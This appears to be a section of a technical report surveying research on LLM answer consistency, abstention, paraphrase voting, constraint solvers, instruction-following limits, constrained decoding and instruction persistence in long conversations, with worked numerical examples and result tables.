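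In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, the vote did little for accuracy, changing it by between −4.7 and +3.8 percentage points across all models and question sets. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, gains and losses nearly cancelled. The vote lost 11.3% of the answers that were right with the original wording (about 4.3 per 100 questions) and corrected 7.2% of the others (about 4.4 per 100), so accuracy went from 38.3% to 38.4%.

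GPT-4o answered fewer SimpleQA questions, because most paraphrases led to no answer for more of them. Its right answers fell from 19.8% to 16.3% of the questions, and its wrong answers from 24.4% to 18.1%. The error rate among its answers barely improved, from about 55% to 53%.

These figures probably understate how well voting works on factual questions, because the researchers counted votes for "right", "wrong" and "not attempted". Software in real use has no such labels and has to count the answers themselves. If four versions of a question give the correct name and five give five different wrong names, the correct name wins when names are counted, but "wrong" wins five to four when labels are counted.

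A cheaper variant asks the model to write its own paraphrases and then give one final answer, all in the same reply. On a subset of SimpleQA, this increased the number of right answers for six of seven models, and Faghih and colleagues count it as an improvement. However, in five of the seven, wrong answers rose by more than right ones:

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
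| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

For GPT-3.5 and the small models, rephrasing mostly replaced abstentions with errors, although the prompt included an instruction to abstain when they lacked the answer. Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no increase in errors.

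### Repairing a set of answers

Voting can't help with related questions, because they have different correct answers. For these, BeliefBank collects the model's answers with their confidences, adds rules that connect them, and passes everything to a solver, a program that searches for the combination of true and false with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for changing an answer is the model's confidence in it, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the rule's weight.

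Suppose a model gives these three answers about swallows (the numbers are invented for illustration):

- A swallow is a bird: yes, confidence 0.9.
- A swallow is a fish: yes, confidence 0.6.
- A swallow has gills: no, confidence 0.7.

There are two rules, each with a weight of 1: a bird is not a fish, and a fish has gills. The model's answers break both. Three yes-or-no statements allow eight combinations:

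| Bird | Fish | Gills | Cost of changed answers | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **0.6** | **0** | **0.6** |
| yes | no | yes | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| no | yes | no | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| no | yes | yes | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| no | no | no | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| no | no | yes | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |

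The solver changes "fish" to "no", because this was the model's least confident answer and changing it fixes both rule violations. Treating the confidences as independent probabilities leads to the same choice. Among the combinations that break no rule, this one has the highest probability, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25, and the next best has 0.11. With hundreds of statements, there are too many combinations to list, but this kind of problem is called weighted MaxSAT, and existing programs search the combinations efficiently.

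Now suppose the model is less sure that a swallow is a bird and more wrong about the rest. It answers yes to all three questions, with confidence 0.6 for bird, 0.9 for fish and 0.7 for gills. These answers break only the first rule. The penalty for dropping "fish" is 0.9 and the penalty for dropping "bird" is 0.6, so the solver drops "bird", which makes the swallow a fish with gills and not a bird. The answers are now consistent, but all three are wrong, because the repair changed the only correct one. Repair helps when wrong answers have lower confidence than the right ones they conflict with, so any weakness in the confidence scores also weakens the repair.

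Kassner and colleagues measure inconsistency as the number of broken rules divided by the number of rules whose condition the system accepts. In the first example, the repair changes it from 2 out of 2 to 0 out of 1. The denominator falls because the rule about fish no longer applies.

### Where the rules come from

BeliefBank needs rules from outside the model. Kassner and colleagues took 2,612 rules from existing databases of general knowledge, selecting the positive ones by hand, and used 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants to set the weights. Such rules, including their assumption that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy never overlap, have exceptions.

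The researchers report that the repair and the reminders improved both accuracy and consistency on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants. The accuracy gain is somewhat suspect, because people labelled only the facts that did not follow from others, and the researchers derived the remaining labels from the same rules the solver used. An answer the solver changed to fit a rule was therefore likely to match a label derived from that rule.

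Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Maieutic Prompting*, let the model write the connected statements itself. They used an early version of GPT-3, which answered "true" both to "One is a number that comes before zero" and to the same sentence with "after". Their method works in four steps:

1. Ask the model to complete both "True, because" and "False, because" for the statement. For the claim that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, one completion was "False, because Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek".
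2. Test each explanation by asking the model whether it is true and whether its negation is true. If the two answers are opposite, keep it. Otherwise, ask for explanations of the explanation, up to two levels deep, and discard branches that never reach a statement passing this test.
3. Use a small inference model to find which statements support or contradict one another.
4. Have a solver choose the truth values that fit best, including the value of the original statement.

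The weight of an explanation comes from step 2. If the model gives "true" a probability p for the explanation and q for its negation, the weight is

(p − q) / (p + q)

With p = 0.8, the weight is 0.6 when q = 0.2 but only 0.07 when q = 0.7. In the second case, the model accepts both a statement and its opposite, so its answers provide almost no evidence about which is true.

On three sets of true-or-false questions about common sense and facts, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.5%, from 54.1% to 69.5% and from 60.3% to 85.2%. The best of the other prompting methods reached 61.4%, 60.8% and 75.4%. The method needs up to 18 explanations per question, each with two tests. Another model now guesses the links, so nobody has to write rules, but its guesses can also be wrong. ConCoRD, a system by Mitchell and colleagues from the same year, also used an inference model to find conflicts between answers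 and a solver to resolve them.

### Solvers with newer models

Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, tested the idea on newer models and compared several ways of getting the confidence scores. Their solver only returns sets of answers that satisfy every rule.

In their first task, the model reads tweets by members of the US Congress and decides which of five moral themes, such as care and harm, each tweet expresses. It also decides which role each person or thing in the tweet plays, such as the one causing harm. The roles must belong to the chosen theme, and no two entities in a tweet may have the same role. When each decision had a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B broke these rules about 1,300 times and GPT-5 about 800 times. The solver reduced both counts to zero.

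The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed and false labels into one number with a maximum of 1. The first figure in each cell is for themes and the second is for roles. For the last column, a single prompt stated the rules in words and asked for all of a tweet's labels together.

| Model | Separate prompts | Separate prompts and solver | One prompt with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.466 / 0.378 | 0.521 / 0.408 | 0.456 / 0.357 |
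| Llama 70B | 0.454 / 0.361 | 0.494 / 0.399 | 0.506 / 0.401 |
| GPT-5 | 0.563 / 0.456 | 0.567 / 0.473 | 0.577 / 0.535 |

(The scores for the small model come from the probability it gave to "true" for each possible label, and those for the other two from repeated sampling.)

The solver clearly helped the small model but hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 did better when it was given the whole problem in one prompt, especially on roles, because separate prompts leave out what the other entities in the tweet are doing. But a single prompt can't guarantee that the labels follow the rules, so a developer who needs that guarantee would still have to check the output.

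In the second task, the model decides whether each pair of expressions in a document refers to the same thing. If A matches B and B matches C, A must match C. The solver helped when the scores were reasonable. On biomedical texts, it raised Mistral 7B's F1 from 0.799 to 0.823 with scores from true-or-false questions. It lowered F1 from 0.599 to 0.577 with the model's stated confidence, and from 0.357 to 0.305 with the weakest scoring method. Across the ten combinations of two document collections and five scoring methods, it made results worse in three.

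Pauk and Pacheco suspect that the rule is ineffective when the separate answers are so poor. The rule can also spread errors. Suppose five expressions refer to one thing and five others refer to another. If the model confidently links one expression from each group, the rule may force the solver to merge the groups, turning one wrong pair into 25.

Rescaling the model's confidence scores raised F1 more than adding the solver did. On the tweets, using multiple-choice prompts, the solver raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 from 0.452 to 0.511 for themes and from 0.281 to 0.318 for roles. The researchers then used labelled tweets to fit a small formula that rescales the confidence scores to make the solver's output match the labels. This raised F1 to 0.638 for themes and 0.512 for roles without changing the language model. The result is better than GPT-5's with a single prompt on themes and slightly worse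 on roles. Llama 3.1 8B is a far smaller model, but the method requires labelled examples of the task.

The solver took about 0.1 seconds per tweet and 3 seconds for a document with 154 pairs. Getting the scores for that document took between 12 seconds and 9 minutes, depending on the method, and stated confidence was the slowest.

### Comparison with training for consistency

Training can make the model itself answer consistently, so that each question again needs only one request. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) do this without using correct answers in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. They put each training question into 4 to 15 prompt templates and train the model to give the answer that more than half of the templates produce, skipping questions without a majority. They also train the model to bring its probabilities under the other templates closer to those under the templates that chose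 the majority answer most confidently.

They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, training on each of 11 datasets raised average agreement from 66.9% to 78.5% and average F1 from 47.5 to 56.5 out of 100. They also tested models trained on one dataset against the others, and F1 improved in 74 of 80 combinations, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to one kind of question.

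The results depended on the quality of the majority answers, just as repair depends on the quality of the confidences:

| Dataset | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 50.9% → 77.0% | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 85.2% → 97.3% | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3% → 75.2% | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 85.0% → 87.0% | 11.5 → 10.0 |

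On the last two, the untrained model's majority answers were often wrong. Training made the model's answers slightly more consistent but did not improve its performance. An older method, which pulls every template toward the average of all templates rather than toward the confident majority, slightly lowered agreement overall.

The training signal came entirely from the untrained model's own votes. A developer without access to the weights can run the same vote on every request and get those majority answers directly, at 4 to 15 times the cost of a single prompt. Neither approach has been shown to help with related questions. Hejabi and colleagues trained for agreement between versions of one question, and that objective does not connect "a swallow is a bird" with "a swallow is not a fish".

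## Many rules in the prompt and hard rules during decoding

The prompts discussed so far contain only a few instructions, but real system prompts often contain dozens. Some users believe that a well-designed page of rules can make a model honest and stable. A developer can also enforce a rule during decoding, so that the model cannot break it.

### Prompts that promise honesty

Users share such pages on forums. They typically offer text to paste into a chat and report that it reduces deception, flattery and drift without retraining. Their evidence is often that a chatbot ran the prompt and said it worked.

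*Can Axiomatic Prompts Act as Global Regularizers in LLMs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more cautiously hypothesizes that a fixed set of abstract principles in the system prompt makes a model's answers vary less when users reword a question or pressure the model. One principle is that a goal and the method of reaching it are inseparable. The post acknowledges that the hypothesis has not been validated at large scale, and that the effect of the principles is hard to separate from the effect of a longer prompt.

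A convincing test needs baseline replies to the same questions, both without the prompt and with unrelated text of the same length in its place. The graders should not know which prompt produced a reply, because cautious phrases can make a reply look more honest than it is. The tester also has to repeat each question in fresh sessions, since replies vary by chance and earlier messages influence later ones. The test can't rely on the model's descriptions of itself, because a prompt that describes the model as honest makes it more likely to call itself honest, even if its factual answers stay the same.

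A second language model is not always a reliable grader either. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions per prompt. Measured compliance was 65.7% when a model acted as judge, but 21.3% when a program checked the rules.

### A ban on filler words

An earlier study by Jehu-Appiah suggested that models reason better in E-Prime, which is English without any form of "to be", because the ban forces them to spell out their reasoning. *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (Jehu-Appiah, 2026) tested this with proper baselines, comparing E-Prime with four other conditions. One banned forms of "to have". Another used a metacognitive prompt, which told the model to examine its own thinking, for example by checking its assumptions and considering other interpretations. A third banned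 20 filler words such as "very", "really" and "just", which Jehu-Appiah expected to have no effect. The fourth was a control with none of these rules.

The plan was to give 130 questions from seven reasoning tasks to six models, four times in each of the five conditions, for a total of 15,600 trials. These are the results for replies that kept to the rules:

| Condition | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, questions about confidence |
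|---|---|---|
| Control | 83.0% | 64.7% |
| No "to be" (E-Prime) | 86.7% | 74.5% |
| Metacognitive prompt | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| No "to have" | 88.4% | 72.4% |
| No filler words | 89.7% | 77.1% |

The metacognitive prompt came third of the four treatments, behind two word bans that contain no instructions about reasoning. It did best on the questions about confidence, which are the most relevant here. But these are 20 multiple-choice questions about grounding confidence in evidence, so they don't measure whether the model's own confidence is calibrated. The filler-word ban achieved about two thirds of the same gain. Without that comparison, it would have been easy to credit the whole improvement to the metacognitive questions.

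The analysis includes 11,919 of the planned 15,600 trials. Jehu-Appiah excluded 1,118 as duplicates from interrupted runs or failed requests, 849 because a program could not find an answer in the reply, and 1,231 E-Prime trials in which the first reply broke the ban and the model had to try again. The compliance filter removed only the remaining 483, which broke a rule in the final count.

The filter still matters because it applies to the word bans but not to the control. If models break a ban more often on hard questions, dropping the replies that break it makes the ban look better. Including those replies lowers the filler-word ban's score from 89.7% to 89.0%, so the bias is small. The filter also removed many of the questions about confidence, which were hard under every prompt. If each condition had the control's mix of tasks, the filler-word ban would score about 88.8% and the metacognitive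 prompt 87.2%, a gap of only 1.6 points.

The ranking also depended on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, the metacognitive prompt was the best of the four, and for GPT-4o mini the filler-word ban was slightly worse than the control. The experiment shows that a rule with no relevant content can improve accuracy about as much as an elaborate one, though not that trivial rules are better in general. An improvement over a bare prompt is therefore weak evidence that the content of a framework matters. After seeing the results, Jehu-Appiah proposed that any such rule pushes a model away from its usual phrasing and towards more careful text, but this explanation is untested.

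### How many rules a model can follow

E-Prime is a single rule, and models broke it in 46% of their first replies. Following a whole page of rules is harder because small failure rates add up, as they do for the claims in a biography. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time and the failures are independent, only 37% of its replies will follow all 100 rules on a page. A model can therefore score high on the share of rules followed and low on the share of replies that follow every rule.

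The best-known test, IFScale, uses the first measure. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) told 20 models to write a business report using every word in a list of 10 to 500 words. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The strongest reasoning models were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, while weaker models declined almost immediately. In most errors, the model left the word out entirely. With 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss words late in the list, but this difference shrank in longer lists, where they missed words throughout.

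Newer models do better on this test. In May 2026, the software company Arize repeated it with a larger vocabulary. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when lists reached about 750 words, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words in a list of 5,000. Some models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output budget on reasoning and wrote almost no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped with a polite explanation that the task was impractical.

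GPT-5.5 fails with far fewer rules when the rules are more varied. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 12 rules drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or making each sentence longer than the last. A program checked every rule. GPT-5.5 was the best model, but when given seven rules, it followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

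These results are compatible, because a report with 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them and would fail a test that requires following every rule. The rules also differ in kind. A model can include a required word at any convenient point, and that rule is then satisfied, but a rule about sentence lengths applies until the text ends. Vasileva found that, with each added rule, structural rules lost twice as large a share of their original success rate as rules about words did.

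Averaged over all models, the chance of satisfying any one of the k rules in a prompt was

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

so each extra rule made all the others slightly less likely to succeed. With eight rules, this gives about 41% per rule, and 5.7% of replies satisfied all eight. (If every model had the same 41% chance on every rule, the figure would be below 0.1%. It is higher because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones.) Within each model, failures were nearly independent, so Vasileva found no combination or order of rules that avoided the problem. Having the model plan before writing made no difference. Having it correct its own text, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed only one or two more rules.

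Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested longer lists, closer to the size of a large system prompt. Models wrote a short essay under five fixed rules about length, structure, punctuation, and the first word and closing sentence, plus a growing list of words to use or avoid. The table shows how often an essay satisfied every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
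| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Part of the drop may come from the task, since a short essay has little room for dozens of required words. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or prose made little difference, except that Gemini did much worse with prose and tables. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and harmed two others.

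Both experiments use artificial rules, but the problem also occurs with real ones. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working AI agents. On average, each instruction has 1,723 words and about 12 rules. According to Kutomanov, the best model followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely.

Nearly all the rules that Vasileva and Eliav tested concern properties of the text that a program can check. An instruction to admit uncertainty is different, because following it requires a judgement about every claim. Their tests don't show how reliably a model would follow it alongside 80 other rules. If it behaves like the other rules that apply to a whole text, adding rules about tone and layout will make the model less likely to follow it. A developer who depends on abstention should therefore test that instruction inside the full system prompt.

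### Asking for a format and forcing it

Developers often need output that other software can read, usually JSON, which arranges data in named fields. A schema specifies the fields and what each may contain. Developers can request this format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions significantly reduced models' ability to reason. Kurt disputed this in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), written for .txt, a company that develops structured-output software. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent check, also attributed most of the original result on Llama 3 8B to poor prompts and unfair comparisons, but still concluded that structured output can reduce accuracy.

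Later experiments measured the effect of requesting a format in the prompt separately from that of enforcing it during decoding. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic and compared four formats with free text. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. They also tested four commercial models, three of which lost almost no accuracy when the format was only requested.

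The averages hide large differences. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) made the same comparison on 200 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Forcing the format caused nearly all the damage for Llama. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that forcing XML, another data format, lowered GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics by 59 points, while requesting XML lowered it by less than three. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends testing the exact model and schema before enforcing anything.

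Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a format lowers accuracy when the problem already takes a model close to its limits. On easy problems, a long JSON schema changed the accuracy of four models by at most four points. On hard ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%.

To test whether the longer prompt caused the loss, Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7%, so most of its loss came from the format. Much of that loss occurred because the output limit cut off many of the long JSON replies. This may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no loss for the same model. GPT-4o mini's loss remained when Fan raised the limit, so truncation cannot be the only cause. However, Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

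The remedy is to let the model reason in free text before it fills in the fields. In a separate run of Fan's experiment, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for free text alone. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer first and reformat the answer in a second request. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both in one reply by applying the constraints only after the model produces a trigger token. When Fan required GPT-4o mini to reply only through a function call, which left no visible room for reasoning, its accuracy was 10%, against 60% in free text.

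### How masking removes doubt

These experiments measure right answers, but a forced format can also hide uncertainty. After setting the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero, which is called masking, the software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

P′(v) = P(v) / A for an allowed token v, where A is the total probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose a model reads a contract and has to say whether it permits subletting. Its probabilities for the first word of the answer are 0.15 for "Yes", 0.10 for "No" and 0.75 for "Unclear". The schema allows only "Yes" and "No", so A is 0.25:

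| Answer | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Unclear | 0.75 | 0 |

The model's most likely answer was that the contract is unclear, but the hard rule now blocks that answer. For a second contract, the model might have assigned 0.60 to "Yes" and 0.40 to "No" from the start, and the software would show the same numbers for both contracts. With greedy decoding, the user gets "Yes" every time, which looks perfectly consistent.

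Masking can also make an uncertain model look confident. If the probabilities had been 0.20, 0.02 and 0.78, masking "Unclear" would raise "Yes" from 0.20 to 0.91. A developer who used 0.91 as a confidence score would show the answer, although the model had given "Unclear" nearly four times the probability of "Yes".

*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of constrained decoding, credits Reddy and colleagues with the result that the size of the distortion depends on A. The standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, works out here as

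D = Σ P′(v) × ln(P′(v) / P(v)) = ln(1 / A)

because masking multiplies every allowed probability by the same factor, 1/A. For the contract, D is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the allowed answers had held 95% of the probability, D would be only 0.05. A developer with access to the original probabilities can record A before masking and treat a low value as a warning. It is not a pure measure of doubt, however, since the model may only have wanted to begin with "The" or "Based on".

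### Why masking one token at a time distorts whole sentences

Longer answers raise a further problem because the software checks only whether the next token can still lead to an allowed text, not how likely the model is to continue that way.

In an invented example, a developer allows only the replies "The bridge opened in 1912" and "Records do not say" to a question about a bridge. Without this restriction, the model would start with "The" 90% of the time. It would then nearly always continue with "date is uncertain", which is not allowed, and would continue with "bridge opened in 1912" only 1% of the time. It would start with "Records" the other 10% of the time, and then continue with "do not say" 90% of the time.

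| Allowed reply | Probability without constraints | Share of the allowed total | Probability with token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1912 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| Records do not say | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

If the model chose between complete sentences, it would produce "Records do not say" 91% of the time. But token masking allows "The" as a first word, and after that only one ending is allowed. Masking therefore makes a model that is uncertain about the date usually state it, even though the list includes a way to express doubt.

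The ideal is to keep the model's relative probabilities for complete allowed texts, as in the third column. Lee and colleagues note that sampling exactly from these probabilities is infeasible in general, because the software would have to consider every possible text. Sequential Monte Carlo methods approximate them by writing several texts in parallel. These texts are called particles, and the method repeats three steps:

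1. Extend each particle by one allowed token.
2. Multiply its weight by A, the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at that point.
3. From time to time, copy particles with high weights and drop those with low weights.

Suppose nine of ten particles start with "The" and one starts with "Records". At the next step, A is 0.01 for each of the nine and 0.9 for the other. The nine have a total weight of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, so the "Records" particle has 0.9 / 0.99 = 91% of the weight, which matches the table. The approximation depends on having enough particles. With ten, there is a 35% chance that none starts with "Records", and the method can't add that beginning later.

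### Full compliance, slower and poorer text

In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) proposed borrowing an idea from databases, where users state rules such as "every patient is a human" and software keeps the data consistent with them. They warned that changing a model's output during decoding often makes the text less coherent.

Mousavi and Termehchy (2024), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Controlled Prompting and Decoding*, then tested a simpler rule, which required Llama 2 to write a sentence containing three to five given words in any grammatical form. They compared prompting with sequential Monte Carlo and with NeuroLogic, which searches for likely sentences and penalizes missing words without forbidding anything. BLEU-4, which has a maximum of 100, measures how closely the wording matches sentences written by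 people.

| Method | Sentences with every word | Time per sentence | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two examples | 38.7% | 1.8 s | 10.6 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo alone | 100% | 22.9 s | 2.6 |
| Same prompt and sequential Monte Carlo | 100% | 30.0 s | 6.2 |
| NeuroLogic alone | 0% | 3.5 s | 0.0 |
| Prompt without examples and NeuroLogic | 83.4% | 5.3 s | 14.8 |

Sequential Monte Carlo satisfied the rule every time, but it took more than ten times as long as prompting and produced worse sentences. Raising the number of particles from 8 to 32 did not improve them. When only the decoder applied the rule, the prompt did not mention the required words, so the model did not lead up to them and the decoder had to insert them where they did not fit. Putting the rule in the prompt as well gave the decoder better sentences to choose from. The softer method then produced the best text in the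 table, but it no longer guaranteed that the rule would be satisfied.

Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, and newer software is faster, so the exact figures are out of date. But the advice to state a rule in the prompt, even when the decoder enforces it, still holds. Lee and colleagues did not test constrained decoding without format instructions, because it produced incoherent output.

### A valid answer can still be wrong

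A decoder can guarantee a date in the right format, but not the right date. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) measured this difference in small models, whose output was often malformed when the schema was only in the prompt:

| Result | Schema in the prompt | Schema forced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

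Forcing the schema removed every formatting error, but it did not increase the number of right answers received by software that accepts only valid output. Without the forced schema, the software accepted 61.5 answers per 100 questions, of which 12.0 were right and 49.5 were wrong. With it, about 11 were right and 88.9 were wrong.

The software rejected malformed replies regardless of whether their answers were correct. 80% of them contained wrong answers, the same share as among the valid replies. Treated as a crude form of abstention, this accidental filter therefore has a targeting score J of about zero. Forcing the schema removed the filter, so no answers were withheld.

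Rules that connect several fields have a similar limit. A schema could forbid a model from labelling a swallow both a bird and a fish. If the "fish" field comes first and the model wrongly fills in "yes", the decoder forces "no" for "bird". The answers are consistent, but the order of the fields determined which one took priority. A solver that repairs the answers afterwards can instead compare the model's confidence in each.

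A schema therefore needs to allow a value for unknown answers. In the contract example, adding "Unclear" to the allowed values raises A from 0.25 to 1, and masking no longer changes anything. For a date or a number, the schema can accept an empty value. The prompt should define what "Unclear" or an empty value means, because readers need to respond differently when the document doesn't contain the answer than when the model doesn't know it.

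Models sometimes choose the extra value, "Unknown", for problems they can solve. A developer can measure this by running labelled questions through the schema with and without "Unknown" and counting the right and wrong answers it removes. If the field comes before any reasoning, the model has to decide whether to choose "Unknown" before it has worked on the question.

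## Whether the behaviour lasts across conversations, sessions and model updates

Most of the experiments so far measured a prompt's effect on a single reply, written just after the prompt. A developer who depends on the prompt needs the effect to last. The effect can end when a user opens a new session, weaken during a long conversation, vary between identical requests, or change when the provider replaces the model. These problems have different causes, so solving one does little to solve the others.

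### New sessions and memory features

A frozen model keeps nothing from a prompt once the text is gone from its context. Even within one chat, it can use its earlier replies only because the software sends their text back to it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this to test 11 commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They put a question, an answer and a user's reaction into a single request and asked the model to answer again. In some requests, they replaced the model's own answer with the opposite one. The models abandoned these planted answers less often than they would have if they had answered afresh, as if the planted answers were their own.

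Many chat products let users save instructions or switch on a memory feature. Since the model's weights stay fixed, the product has to store this information outside the model and insert it into the context of later conversations. A saved request to admit uncertainty therefore works like any other prompt, and it stops working if the user deletes it or the software leaves it out. To check whether the model itself has become more cautious, a user can turn off both features, open a new session and ask the same questions again.

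### Long conversations

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the software has to drop or summarize older messages, and an instruction from the first message may disappear. Keeping the instruction in the system prompt avoids this if the software always sends the full system prompt. But a model can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context.

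Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about school. Four language models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns, on a scale from 0 to 54. The description of the student stayed in the system prompt throughout, and in some conversations the software added reminders:

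| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific corrections, when the rating had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Another model wrote the specific corrections after comparing the student's recent behaviour with the first rating. No type of reminder stopped the decline. The software showed each reminder for only one reply and then removed it. With the two kinds of fixed reminder, the rating changed by less than one point over four turns that included a reminder, but fell by about five points over four turns without one. (The second figure includes the early decline, before any reminders.)

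Part of the decline may come from the conversation itself, because a student who has already described a chaotic school day has less left to tell. That cannot explain why reminders helped, so the system prompt must also have lost some of its influence.

Simple rules seem to last better. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and followed it with questions that invited longer answers. On average, 90.9% of replies completed the task and kept the rule at turn 3, and 90.0% did so at turn 12, so most of the failures were unrelated to the length of the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%. In a separate test of the other six models, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Some of the paper's breakdowns of its results conflict,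 so small differences between models mean little.

In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule when asked, so asking a chatbot whether it remembers an instruction is a poor test of whether it will follow it. Restating the rule fully corrected 53% of Gemini's failures and between 67% and 100% for each of the other models that had failures. But reminders have to be kept up to date. When the user had changed the rule and the software kept inserting the old one, the models followed the old rule in 74% of cases.

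Where an instruction appears also affects how often models follow it. In an experiment reported in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instructions 26% of the time when the instructions appeared in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. An instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position did, so repeating an instruction in the prompt won't always make models follow it.

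None of these experiments tested an instruction to admit uncertainty. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer because it measured abstention directly. GPT-4o mini was given the same final question after up to eight earlier ones. As the conversation grew longer, the model became worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions if all the earlier ones were answerable, but its abstention stayed about the same or improved slightly if they were all unanswerable. The earlier exchanges seem to act as examples of how to reply.

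One confident reply can have a similar effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) put a confident earlier answer into the conversation and then gave the model evidence that did not settle the question. The earlier answer lowered abstention by 32 percentage points for a Gemma model and by 7 points for gpt-oss. An abstention prompt that works on isolated questions may therefore work less well in ordinary use, where a question often follows a series of confident answers.

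### When the user disagrees

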